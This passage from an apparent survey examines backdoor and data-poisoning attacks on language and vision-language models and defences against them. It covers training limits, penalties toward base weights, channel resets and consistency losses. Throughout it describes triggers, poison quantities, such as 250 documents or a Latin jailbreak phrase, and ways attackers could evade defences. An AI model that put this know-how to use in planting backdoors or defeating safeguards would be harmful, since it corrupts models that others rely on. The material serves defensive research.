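LoRA had the lower attack success rate in all three comparisons, but the differences are small. Every rate is a multiple of 1/99, so the test probably used 99 prompts, and the gaps would be six, four and two prompts. With a success rate near 90% on 99 prompts, the standard error is about three percentage points. The paper reports one figure for each model and no variation between runs. Even if LoRA's advantage here is real, an attack success rate of 85% means that LoRA did not prevent the backdoor.

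### Changing the rank and nothing else

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of rank, in which the learning rate, the number of steps and everything else stayed the same across ranks. Lelle trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small text-only language model, to label prompts as benign or as injections, meaning text that tries to hijack another language model. The training data contained 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example was an injection preceded by the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labeled "benign".

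| LoRA rank | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

At rank 8, three random seeds gave success rates between 51.7% and 55.0%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Lelle also kept LoRA's constant α at 16, so the factor α/r multiplying the correction halved each time the rank doubled. The higher-rank models learned the backdoor better despite the smaller factor. The low rank did not reduce accuracy on the task itself, where one percentage point corresponds to about one test prompt.

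This agrees with the direction of Liang and colleagues' result and avoids their problem with learning rates. However, an attacker might easily overcome the protection by adding a few more poisoned examples. At rank 16, the attack's success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 56% with 19 and 94% with 24, so halving the rank did about as much as removing six poisoned examples out of 25. Lelle didn't test larger amounts of poison at rank 8, so the number of extra examples needed is unknown.

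The base model matters at least as much. With the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 at rank 16, five poisoned examples gave the attack a 58% success rate, whereas five had no effect on the 1.5B model. The attack on the 7B model was fully reliable by 15 examples. Many VLMs contain language models of around 7 billion parameters, so a rank that partly protects a 1.5B model may protect them very little.

### Moderate fitting

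The idea of limiting what a model can learn so that it misses the backdoor predates this work on LoRA. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues observed that a pre-trained text model trained on poisoned data first learns the patterns most examples share, which serve the ordinary task, and only later learns the rarer link between the trigger and the attacker's label. They proposed keeping the model in the earlier stage by limiting its capacity, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data (epochs).

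Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA wasn't enough. LoRA limits the rank of the correction to each weight matrix separately, but a model has dozens of matrices, so together the corrections can still vary in many ways. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a limit across the whole model. They combined all the trainable parameters into one vector and had a small network generate it through a bottleneck, which could be as narrow as a single number.

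In one test, Zhu and colleagues applied the bottleneck to adapters, small trainable modules inserted into the model. The model, RoBERTa-base, judged film reviews, and the trigger was a set of meaningless words. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

Other triggers were harder to suppress. The next table shows results on the same task when the trigger was a fixed extra sentence or a biblical style of writing. Each cell lists results from the loosest limit to the tightest. The bottleneck rows use LoRA, and the others use full fine-tuning.

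| Limit | Trigger | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, 32 to 1 | Extra sentence | 100% → 42.2% | 94.6% → 92.8% |
| Bottleneck, 32 to 1 | Biblical style | 86.0% → 60.9% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
| Epochs, 15 to 1 | Extra sentence | 100% → 35.2% | 94.6% → 90.8% |
| Epochs, 15 to 1 | Biblical style | 87.3% → 61.8% | 94.3% → 93.8% |
| Learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Extra sentence | 100% → 60.8% | 94.8% → 91.6% |
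| Learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Biblical style | 86.2% → 42.2% | 94.2% → 91.8% |

Some of the remaining attack success in the biblical rows may be ordinary error, since a model can misjudge an oddly written review without any backdoor. Still, the extra sentence succeeded as a trigger at least 35% of the time even under the tightest limits, which lowered accuracy by two to four points. More poison also weakened the protection. With the bottleneck at 1, an attack triggered by unusual sentence structure succeeded 42% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned and 66% of the time at 20%.

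Zhu and colleagues also tried fewer epochs and lower learning rates on VGG16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Together, these limits sharply reduced the success of a patch trigger, with some loss of accuracy, but didn't stop a trigger that blended a pattern over the whole image. The same two kinds of trigger also had different success rates in *BackdoorVLM* at a 1% poisoning rate. In both studies, the model seems to have learned the conspicuous pattern too early for a limit on training to help.

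Pre-training may be necessary for the two stages to appear in this order. Earlier work on image classifiers trained from scratch found that the loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model can already extract ordinary features, which gives it a head start on the real task. Fine-tuned VLMs also have this head start, though a task with unfamiliar images would reduce it.

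Moderate fitting is hard to reconcile with the claim that LoRA does worse with wrong labels. If models learn common patterns first and memorize exceptions later, a tight limit on fitting should protect against random label errors too, but Liang and colleagues found the reverse at low rank. Perhaps limiting rank has a different effect from limiting training time, or perhaps the higher learning rate they used at low rank caused the result. Running their label-flipping test with one learning rate for each total amount of training would help separate these explanations.

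Moderate fitting has remained a method for classifiers. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, lists it as a defence for classification but not for text generation.

### From text classifiers to VLMs

On LLaVA-1.5, *BackdoorVLM* mostly found the opposite of what Liang and colleagues would predict. However, it used the same learning rate for both methods, while Liang and colleagues used a different rate for each.

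The text results may also not carry over to VLMs because the behaviours they test are so simple. In the BERT experiments the attacker needs to flip one label, and in Lelle's the whole answer is a single word. A low rank might make a more varied behaviour, such as the Mona Lisa backdoor, harder to learn. That would favour LoRA as a defence, but no VLM experiment has shown this.

Image triggers also reach the trained layers differently from text triggers. A text trigger adds a few tokens, while an image trigger can alter hundreds of feature vectors at once and may therefore produce a difference large and consistent enough to remain after LoRA projects the features onto a few directions. VLM recipes also often train the projector in full and apply LoRA only to the language model, so the rank limit doesn't apply to the projector, which can hold a backdoor by itself.

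The robot-control test in *AttackVLA* is still the closest thing to a rank sweep with images. Both clean performance and the backdoor's success rose with rank, so a low rank made the robot worse at its ordinary tasks. A low rank had not hurt the clean performance of Lelle's classifier, probably because sorting prompts into two groups is much easier than moving objects with a robot arm. On harder visual tasks, a rank low enough to block a backdoor may also be too low for the model to learn the task.

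In the same study, the backdoor's success rate first rose and then fell as training continued, which the researchers attributed to the model relying more and more on the clean data. Zhu and colleagues' two stages predict only the rise. Stopping a run like this early to avoid the backdoor could therefore leave the success rate near its peak.

The backdoor half of the theory doesn't cover feature-matching poisons such as Shadowcast. Their attacker wants training on the altered low-fuel photo to change the answer for a real check-engine light, so the updates from the two images should overlap as much as possible. This makes the poison more like flipped labels than a backdoor, and under the theory a low rank should help the attacker. Xu and colleagues' results, all obtained with LoRA, are consistent with that prediction but can't test it.

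The theory also covers only backdoors introduced by the fine-tuning data. When the base model already contains a backdoor, resistance to change is a drawback. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on text models usually leaves such backdoors working close to 100% of the time.

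## Trials of regularization as a defence

A penalty on distance from the base model limits how far the weights can move, which LoRA's rank does not. If W₀ stands for the base weights and W for the weights during training, the loss becomes

L_task(W) + (λ/2) ‖W − W₀‖²

The second term adds up the squared changes to all the trained weights, and λ sets how strongly those changes are penalized. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large λ leaves the weights almost unchanged.

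Distance between weights is a rough guide to behaviour, since a big change to some weights may barely affect the output while a small change to others affects it a lot. An alternative is to penalize changes in the output probabilities:

L_task + λ_KL · D_KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p is the trained model's distribution over the next token and p₀ is the base model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p log(p/p₀) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the trained model gives high probability to a token that was unlikely under the base model.

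### Weight decay pulls in a different direction

Ordinary weight decay pulls every trained weight toward zero, while a penalty on distance from the base model pulls each one toward its original value. If full fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, the penalty pulls it back toward 0.8.

With LoRA, both penalties pull the model toward the base model, because the pretrained weight of 0.8 is frozen and only the correction of 0.1 can shrink. Weight decay acts on the matrices A and B, and if they shrink to zero, so does their product BA, leaving the base model unchanged.

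In LoRA training, weight decay pulls the model toward the base model, but at common settings the pull is tiny. The optimizer AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay) at every step. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.01, this shrinks each weight by one part in ten million per step, or 0.1% after 10,000 steps.

### An illustration with one weight

A made-up model with a single trainable weight w shows what a stronger penalty would do. The weight starts at zero. A trigger feature of strength s appears in a share p of the training examples and is absent from the rest. The model's response to the trigger is ws, and the attacker wants it to be 1. Training minimizes

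(p/2)(ws − 1)² + (λ/2)w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = ps/(ps² + λ), so the learned response is

ws = ps² / (ps² + λ)

| Feature | p | s | Response, λ = 0.01 | Response, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and weak | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Rare and strong | 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Common and weak | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

With λ = 0.01, the penalty halves the response to a rare, weak trigger but barely reduces the response to a strong one. The response depends on the square of the trigger's strength, s, so a trigger ten times as strong makes up for having one hundredth as many poisoned examples. An attacker can in effect raise s by designing a trigger that stands out in feature space.

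Increasing λ to 1 halves the response to the strong trigger but cuts the response to the common feature to a third. The common feature could be anything the user wants the model to learn. The penalty also has the same effect on a rare, weak trigger as on a rare, weak feature of the real task, such as an unusual road sign.

The example's numbers don't apply to a VLM, because real models have many weights that share features and training usually stops before it reaches the minimum. The example only shows why a penalty that works on faint triggers might fail on conspicuous ones.

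### Moving a projector back toward its base weights

Nobody seems to have published a test of either penalty on poisoned VLM data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) sorts recent VLM defences into cleaning during fine-tuning, attention analysis and input perturbation. Its own method edits the adapter weights after training.

The closest thing to a test of regularization as a defence also works after training. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reset part of a backdoored model's projector to its base values. They trained only the projector in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B (in Qwen's case, four merger modules) and planted six backdoors in each. Five made the model answer a triggered image with a fixed taunt, and one inserted the taunt into an otherwise normal answer.

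Their method, called PSR, resets some output channels to their base weights. To choose them, it disturbs each channel by up to 1.6% in the direction that most increases the loss on 256 clean examples, and learns a score for how well each channel withstands this. It then resets the lowest-scoring channels, which make up 30% of each layer in the recommended setting. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also reset the same number of randomly chosen channels. The table gives the range of attack success rates over the six backdoors.

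| Model and task | No defence | Random channels reset | Chosen channels reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 92.4–99.4% | 0.7–34.1% | 0.0–1.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 94.2–99.9% | 0.2–53.0% | 0.1–1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 91.3–99.3% | 16.4–67.8% | 0.0–1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 90.6–96.3% | 4.0–13.1% | 0.0–0.6% |

The random column is the most relevant to a penalty toward the base model, because it involves no search for suspicious channels. Resetting a random part of the projector to its base values weakened every backdoor, often drastically, while CIDEr on clean captions stayed at 122 or above. Losing many fine-tuned channels apparently harms ordinary captioning less than it harms the backdoors.

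Clean accuracy on questions also held up, except under the VLOOD attack. VLOOD had already damaged the models, leaving LLaVA-1.5 with 41.6% accuracy, and PSR lowered that to 26.6%.

Resetting everything removes the backdoor along with the fine-tuning. On Qwen3-VL, ASR fell to zero for the four attacks Liu and colleagues tested this way, but CIDEr fell to 68.8, compared with 123 to 126 when they reset 30%. Some of that difference is probably due to caption style, which the base model never learned.

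Setting the chosen channels to zero instead of to their base values also removed the backdoors, but CIDEr dropped to between 97 and 118. Resetting to the base values works much better, which is a reason to prefer a penalty toward the base model over ordinary weight decay in full fine-tuning.

Resetting channels in only one layer of each merger worked badly. ASR was between 82.7% and 97.5% when the reset covered only the first layer, and between 31.3% and 67.0% when it covered only the second. A penalty that covered only some of the trained layers might have the same weakness.

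Training can adapt to a penalty by finding a backdoor that needs only small changes, whereas an ordinary backdoor isn't trained to survive a reset. Liu and colleagues tested whether attackers who knew about PSR could adapt to it. The strongest attacker simulated the whole procedure during training and optimized the backdoor to survive it. After the real reset, the highest ASR for any of these attackers was 2.9%. This is encouraging, but every attack targeted only the projector, and the attacker's answer was always the same short phrase. A backdoor that requires varied answers, or one in the language model, could behave differently.

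### Keeping the outputs close

Text-only research has tested the KL penalty directly, though on a different problem. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers in one field may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on sets of 5,400 harmful examples, with and without a KL penalty (λ_KL = 0.1). A language model judged the answers. In the table, "broad" means misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" means misaligned answers to questions in the field of the training data.

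| Training data | Broad, no penalty | Broad, KL | Narrow, no penalty | Narrow, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by more than 90% on all four datasets, but narrow misalignment by only 31% to 62%. A backdoor is more like the narrow behaviour, since the poisoned examples teach it directly and it doesn't have to spread to other topics. However, the experiments used no triggers, and each figure comes from a single run.

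Another reason for caution is that Kaczér and colleagues compute the penalty on the training data itself, so a poisoned example contributes to both the task loss and the penalty. Making poisoned examples rarer shrinks both contributions in the same proportion. Therefore, at least when the model can easily tell triggered inputs from clean ones, rarity alone doesn't help the defender the way it does with a penalty on the weights.

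Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the base model gives the attacker's token a probability of one in a million. If the model can treat a triggered input separately from other inputs, the combined loss on that input is lowest when the attacker's token has a probability of about 0.69 with λ_KL = 0.1, and about 0.09 with λ_KL = 1. The setting in the experiments could therefore still leave the attacker's answer most likely, though a much stronger penalty might stop it.

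A stronger penalty also prevents more useful learning. Even λ_KL = 0.1 was too strong for one harmless task, in which Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three versions with swapped symbols, while the penalized model stayed at 0% or 1%. The base model assigns very high probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, and the penalty discourages the fine-tuned model from departing from the base model's predictions.

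On questions in Faroese, a language that the base model handled poorly, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. But when a smaller model was trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 90.7% without a penalty to 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 and 61.3% at a strength of 1, which is below the 66.3% it scored before training. How much accuracy a VLM would lose to the penalty probably depends on how far its new task departs from what it already does. Learning a house style for captions changes many output probabilities, even if it requires no new knowledge.

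Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalizing the squared distance between the two models' internal features. The penalty had almost no effect on misalignment at any strength they tried, and it didn't hinder the symbol-swapping task either. It may have been too weak to constrain anything, so this result is limited evidence about feature penalties in general.

The researchers' preferred method added 5% of carefully chosen harmless data to the training set. It reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average but left the narrow behaviour, which is what a defence against backdoors needs to remove, as strong as before.

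### RobustIT

Researchers have tested other kinds of regularization on poisoned VLM data. These methods penalize or suppress behaviour that the researchers associate with triggers, rather than keeping the model close to its base.

RobustIT, from *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, has the best reported results of the regularization defences. The researchers fine-tuned Otter, a Flamingo-type model, on a large instruction dataset with 1% of the examples poisoned. They trained only the adapters and the word-embedding and output layers.

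RobustIT adds two things to this recipe. The first is a consistency loss:

‖H(x) − H(x′)‖² + ‖E(t) − E(t′)‖²

H(x) denotes the adapter's features for an image x, and x′ is the same image after a horizontal flip or a slight colour change. E(t) is the embedding of the instruction t, and t′ is the same instruction with some words dropped or replaced by synonyms. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after a flip, but a trigger depends on an exact pattern, so requiring the model to give both versions similar features should make it rely less on the trigger.

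The other addition switches off half of the adapter's channels, choosing those with the strongest average response over the current and earlier batches. The researchers reason that triggers produce unusually strong activations.

They tested seven existing attacks. The columns without a defence show how well each attack still worked with the encoder and the core of the language model frozen.

| Attack | COCO, no defence | COCO, RobustIT | Flickr30K, no defence | Flickr30K, RobustIT |
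|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 15.6% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 32.3% | 0.9% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Blended pattern | 95.4% | 0.9% | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| Hidden pattern (SSBA) | 81.4% | 0.9% | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| Altered frequencies (FTrojan) | 60.5% | 1.1% | 60.9% | 0.1% |
| Image and text (TrojVQA) | 98.6% | 0.9% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Optimized (VL-Trojan) | 99.1% | 0.4% | 97.2% | 3.4% |

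Freezing alone left attack success rates (ASRs) between 14% and 99%, lowest for the plain patch and near the top of that range for the optimized triggers, much as in the experiments on OpenFlamingo. RobustIT reduced every attack's ASR to below 4%. An unpoisoned model has an ASR of about 1% on COCO by chance, so little of the attacks' effect remained.

RobustIT didn't reduce clean performance. CIDEr on Flickr30K rose for every attack, for instance from 34.5 to 38.7 with the blended pattern, and on unpoisoned data it rose from 36.1 to 54.1. Such a large gain without any poisoning suggests that RobustIT changed the style or length of the captions. The word-overlap score BLEU-4 rose only from 16.2 to 17.9.

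A further experiment used the VL-Trojan attack on COCO to separate the two parts:

| Training | ASR | Clean CIDEr | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.9% | 69.2 | 1,206 s |
| Silenced channels only | 8.0% | 74.8 | 1,203 s |
| Consistency loss only | 3.3% | 67.1 | 1,359 s |
| Both | 0.6% | 74.4 | 1,373 s |

The full method took 14% longer. The undefended ASR in this experiment is lower than the 99.1% in the main comparison, and 20 minutes is far too short for three passes over the dataset's 2.8 million examples, so the experiment presumably used less data.

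The results for silenced channels don't fit the researchers' explanation very well. They update the channel scores with the rule

new score = β × old score + (1 − β) × score from the current batch

and they tried several values of β. At β = 1 the scores never change, so the method silences the same half of the channels throughout, whatever the trigger does. This gave an ASR of 8.0%, about as good as the 7.0% at β = 0.9 and much better than the 24.6% at β = 0.1. It also matches the "silenced channels only" row of the table almost digit for digit, so that row probably used β = 1. Unless the starting scores already contained information about the trigger, switching off an arbitrary half of the adapter was enough to remove most of the backdoor. This recalls PSR's random resets, and it suggests that the defence works at least partly by giving the model less room to learn.

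All seven attacks predate RobustIT, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the consistency loss could choose a trigger that survives flips and small colour changes, such as a symmetrical grey pattern across the whole image. The trigger's features would already be similar in both versions of the image, so the loss would have little to penalize. RobustIT did stop a blended pattern that covered the whole image, but nobody had designed that pattern to be symmetrical or colourless. The near-zero rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know which defence they face.

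### Comparing two views of an image

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, also train on altered copies of each image, but with weaker results. They cover, scramble or replace a random patch that takes up 1% to 5% of the image, and add three terms to the loss:

- a penalty when the model's internal features differ between the original and the altered image
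- a penalty when its output probabilities are too similar for the two images
- a penalty when the output probabilities are too concentrated on a few tokens

Fang and colleagues argue that penalizing similar outputs should weaken the backdoor most, because a backdoored model gives the same fixed answer whether or not a small patch of the image has changed, while ordinary captions vary a little. But a model that is confident and correct also gives the same answer to both images, so the term penalizes it too.

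They poisoned 5% of the data and tested six attacks meant to make the model say "banana". On COCO with OpenFlamingo, the results were:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| Blended pattern | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.9% | 38.7% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.7% | 45.8% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 98.1% | 27.1% |
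| Image and text together | 98.9% | 30.7% |

Clean CIDEr fell from 98.9 to 89.4. Otter and BLIP-2 gave similar results, with ASRs between 31% and 60% under the defence. Training required about twice as much computation because the model has to process both versions of every image. The defence isn't one to rely on, since it lowers the caption score by about a tenth and attacks still succeed a quarter to three fifths of the time.

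Keeping the features consistent, the simplest part of the method, gave most of the benefit, reducing ASR against the patch from 98.1% to 65.6%. Adding the penalty on similar outputs reduced it to 53.7%, and then adding the penalty on concentrated probabilities reduced it to 48.7%. Fang and colleagues nevertheless describe the output penalty as the core of the method.

RobustIT's consistency loss looks much like the feature term but performed far better. The results aren't directly comparable, because RobustIT was tested at a fifth of the poisoning rate and on different training data. RobustIT also flips and recolours the whole image, which alters the trigger itself, whereas a random patch covering a few percent of the image usually misses a small trigger and leaves most of a large one intact. Fang and colleagues don't report attacks designed to evade their method either.

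### When the base model already contains the backdoor

A penalty toward the base model also preserves any backdoor in the base model. In the one-weight example, suppose w starts at a value that produces the attacker's response and the fine-tuning data never contains the trigger. The task loss then doesn't depend on w, so the penalty keeps w at its starting value.

Two defences for this situation push the model away from its base. The researchers behind *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* propose one of them, called RoRA, for text classifiers. They argue that LoRA leaves backdoors in place because its correction is too small. For a simplified model with a single layer, they prove that the correction overrides the backdoor once its scale s exceeds

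s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

The first ratio compares how strongly the base weights favour the attacker's label on triggered text with how strongly the LoRA correction favours the right one. The second compares the largest singular value (roughly, the greatest stretching effect) of the base weights with that of the correction. If the first ratio is 1 and the largest singular values are 10 for the base weights and 0.1 for the correction, the correction has to be a hundred times larger. Multiplying ordinary LoRA corrections by a large number did eventually lower ASR, but a factor of 128 also damaged clean accuracy.

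RoRA therefore changes the training as well. It randomly drops 10% of the base model's contribution, so that the correction has to learn more of the task. It also penalizes overlap between the correction and the singular vectors of the base weights, which is meant to keep the correction away from directions that the trigger uses. After training, it scales up the correction in each layer until its largest singular value matches that of the base weights.

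The overlap penalty is ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖², where the columns of U and V are singular vectors of the base weights. It penalizes some directions more than others only if U and V omit some of these vectors. If the base weight matrix is square and has full rank, and U and V include all its singular vectors, the penalty equals ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which is ordinary weight decay and pulls the correction toward zero. Then only the dropout and the rescaling would move the model away from its base.

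The attackers' triggers were a rare word ("mn") and a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film. The table compares ordinary LoRA with RoRA after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Task and trigger | Model | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RoRA | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word | BERT | 99.7% | 7.5% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Film reviews, word | RoBERTa | 99.7% | 6.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
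| Film reviews, word | LLaMA | 100% | 2.3% | 95.9% | 93.7% |
| Film reviews, sentence | BERT | 100% | 10.5% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Grammar, sentence | BERT | 100% | 60.1% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Grammar, sentence | RoBERTa | 99.8% | 74.9% | 82.4% | 79.4% |

RoRA worked well on film reviews and poorly on grammar with the sentence trigger. Full fine-tuning did no better on grammar, leaving ASR at 98% or more for both triggers and all three models. RoRA is also sensitive to how much of the base contribution is dropped. With LLaMA and the word trigger, dropping 5% instead of 10% left ASR at 54.1%. A defender would find this setting hard to choose, because clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem and they can't measure ASR without knowing the trigger.

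In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) try to remove a backdoor from a CLIP image encoder by changing the features it produces. They keep all of CLIP's weights frozen and insert 50 trainable vectors, called visual prompts, into each of the encoder's later layers. They train these prompts on 16 clean labelled images per class, both to classify the images correctly and to make the features as different as possible from the original CLIP features, measured by cosine similarity. This tends to remove features that don't help with classification, which they hope include the response to the trigger.

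To create the backdoors, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The hardest attack to remove was BadCLIP, whose trigger is optimized for this type of model. Repulsive prompt tuning cut its ASR on ImageNet from 99.8% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 61.3% to 61.8%. CleanCLIP, an earlier defence that retrains the whole model on clean data, left ASR at 89.7%. Repulsive prompt tuning also cut ASR to 0.11% or less for five other attacks. It largely restored correct classification of images with BadCLIP triggers, with an accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 55.3% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

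They also put a backdoored CLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5-13B and counted how many captions of triggered images named the attacker's object:

| Encoder | ASR | BLEU on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | – | 7.65 |
| Backdoored, no defence | 95.1% | 6.22 |
| CleanCLIP | 23.0% | 4.32 |
| Prompt tuning without repulsion | 81.2% | 4.64 |
| Prompt tuning with repulsion | 0.0% | 4.51 |

Prompt tuning with and without repulsion gave almost the same caption quality, so the repulsion itself must have removed the backdoor. But both had much lower BLEU scores than the undefended model, because the prompts had learned to keep the features that help sort images into classes, and captions need others, such as where things are and what they are doing. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photos, also fell, from 30.8% to 16.8% for the model attacked with BadCLIP. An encoder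 that discards everything one set of labels doesn't need harms a VLM more than a classifier, because a VLM has to answer questions about whatever its users show it.

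## Experiments that vary the amount of clean data

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 50 poisoned examples and 3,500 clean ones, a mixture in which Shadowcast usually succeeded. Increasing the clean examples to 35,000 lowers the poisoning rate from 1.4% to 0.14%, but the 50 poisoned examples remain. The added data makes the model safer if the attack needs a certain share of the data, but not if it needs only a certain number of poisoned examples.

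Almost all of the direct evidence on this question comes from text-only models and one small digit classifier.

### Share or number

The one-weight model used earlier for regularization can give either answer. When the loss is averaged over all examples, the model's response to the trigger is ps²/(ps² + λ), where p is the poisoning rate. With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, increasing the clean data from 3,500 to 35,000 examples lowers the response from 0.58 to 0.12, because each poisoned example contributes less to the loss while the penalty stays the same.

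If we add up the losses instead and keep the penalty fixed, the response becomes

ks² / (ks² + Λ)

where k is the number of poisoned examples and Λ is the strength of the penalty. The number of clean examples has dropped out. With Λ = 35.5, which matches the first calculation for the smaller dataset, the response is 0.58 at both sizes.

Real fine-tuning is usually closer to the sum. In one pass over the data, the model trains on each poisoned example once, no matter how many clean examples there are. In a batch of 32, that example contributes 1/32 of the gradient at either dataset size. Adding clean data also makes the run longer, which adds some weight decay, though very little at common settings.

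The answer changes if the user fixes the number of training steps instead of the number of passes. One pass over the smaller dataset takes about 111 steps. After 111 steps on the larger dataset, the model would have trained on only a tenth of the data, and so on about five poisoned examples instead of 50.

The one-weight model also assumes that training on clean examples never changes the response to the trigger. This assumption is reasonable for a rare and distinctive trigger, but wrong for a trigger that closely resembles ordinary inputs or an attack with no trigger.

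### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

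The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

In most of these runs, larger models were trained on larger datasets. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack was about equally effective.

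Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what someone adapting a VLM would do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word Latin phrase followed. The training sets contained:

- harmful requests with the phrase, paired with harmful answers (the poison)
- harmful requests without the phrase, paired with refusals
- harmless instructions with ordinary answers

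The total ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each model made one pass over its data, and the researchers highlighted the median of five runs for each setting. ASR depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The fit is rough, since the formula can't give an ASR above 86% and one of the tested models reached 96%. Still, it suggests that an attacker would need only about four more poisoned examples if the set grew by 99,000.

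The same thing happened when GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service to switch to German after a trigger. ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90. That agrees with the text experiments on moderate fitting, where gentler training also weakened backdoors.

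In the Llama experiment, the number of refusals without the trigger always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment shows that such instructions barely dilute a jailbreak backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of adding more clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones.

### An attack that depends on the share

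A 2026 attack called phantom transfer gave the opposite result. In this attack, a model instructed to admire something, such as Stalin or the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the admired subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still pick up the admiration, even models from a different family. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and the poisoned share was 40% in both cases.

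By itself, this comparison shows only that doubling the number of poisons made no difference, which would also happen if 2,000 were already enough. A more informative result is that poisoned answers to open-ended questions had no effect when the other half of the data was clean answers. They worked when the other half was poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic, which have a much weaker effect. So the clean answers seem to have counteracted the poison.

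The results probably differ because the basic attack has no trigger. It is meant to change the model's attitude on all inputs, so every clean answer trains the model in the opposite direction. The harmless instructions in the Llama experiment did not contain the Latin trigger phrase, so training on them hardly changed how the model responded to it.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from earlier work on hidden traits without a trigger. In that work, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model almost stopped the trait from spreading. In the paper's own experiments, which add a trigger, clean data has the opposite effect.

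### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned examples did little or nothing alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose followers believe that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to reply only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The replies contained only numbers, so no training example included a German word. For the clean data, the original model continued sequences without the German instruction for users with other names or no name.

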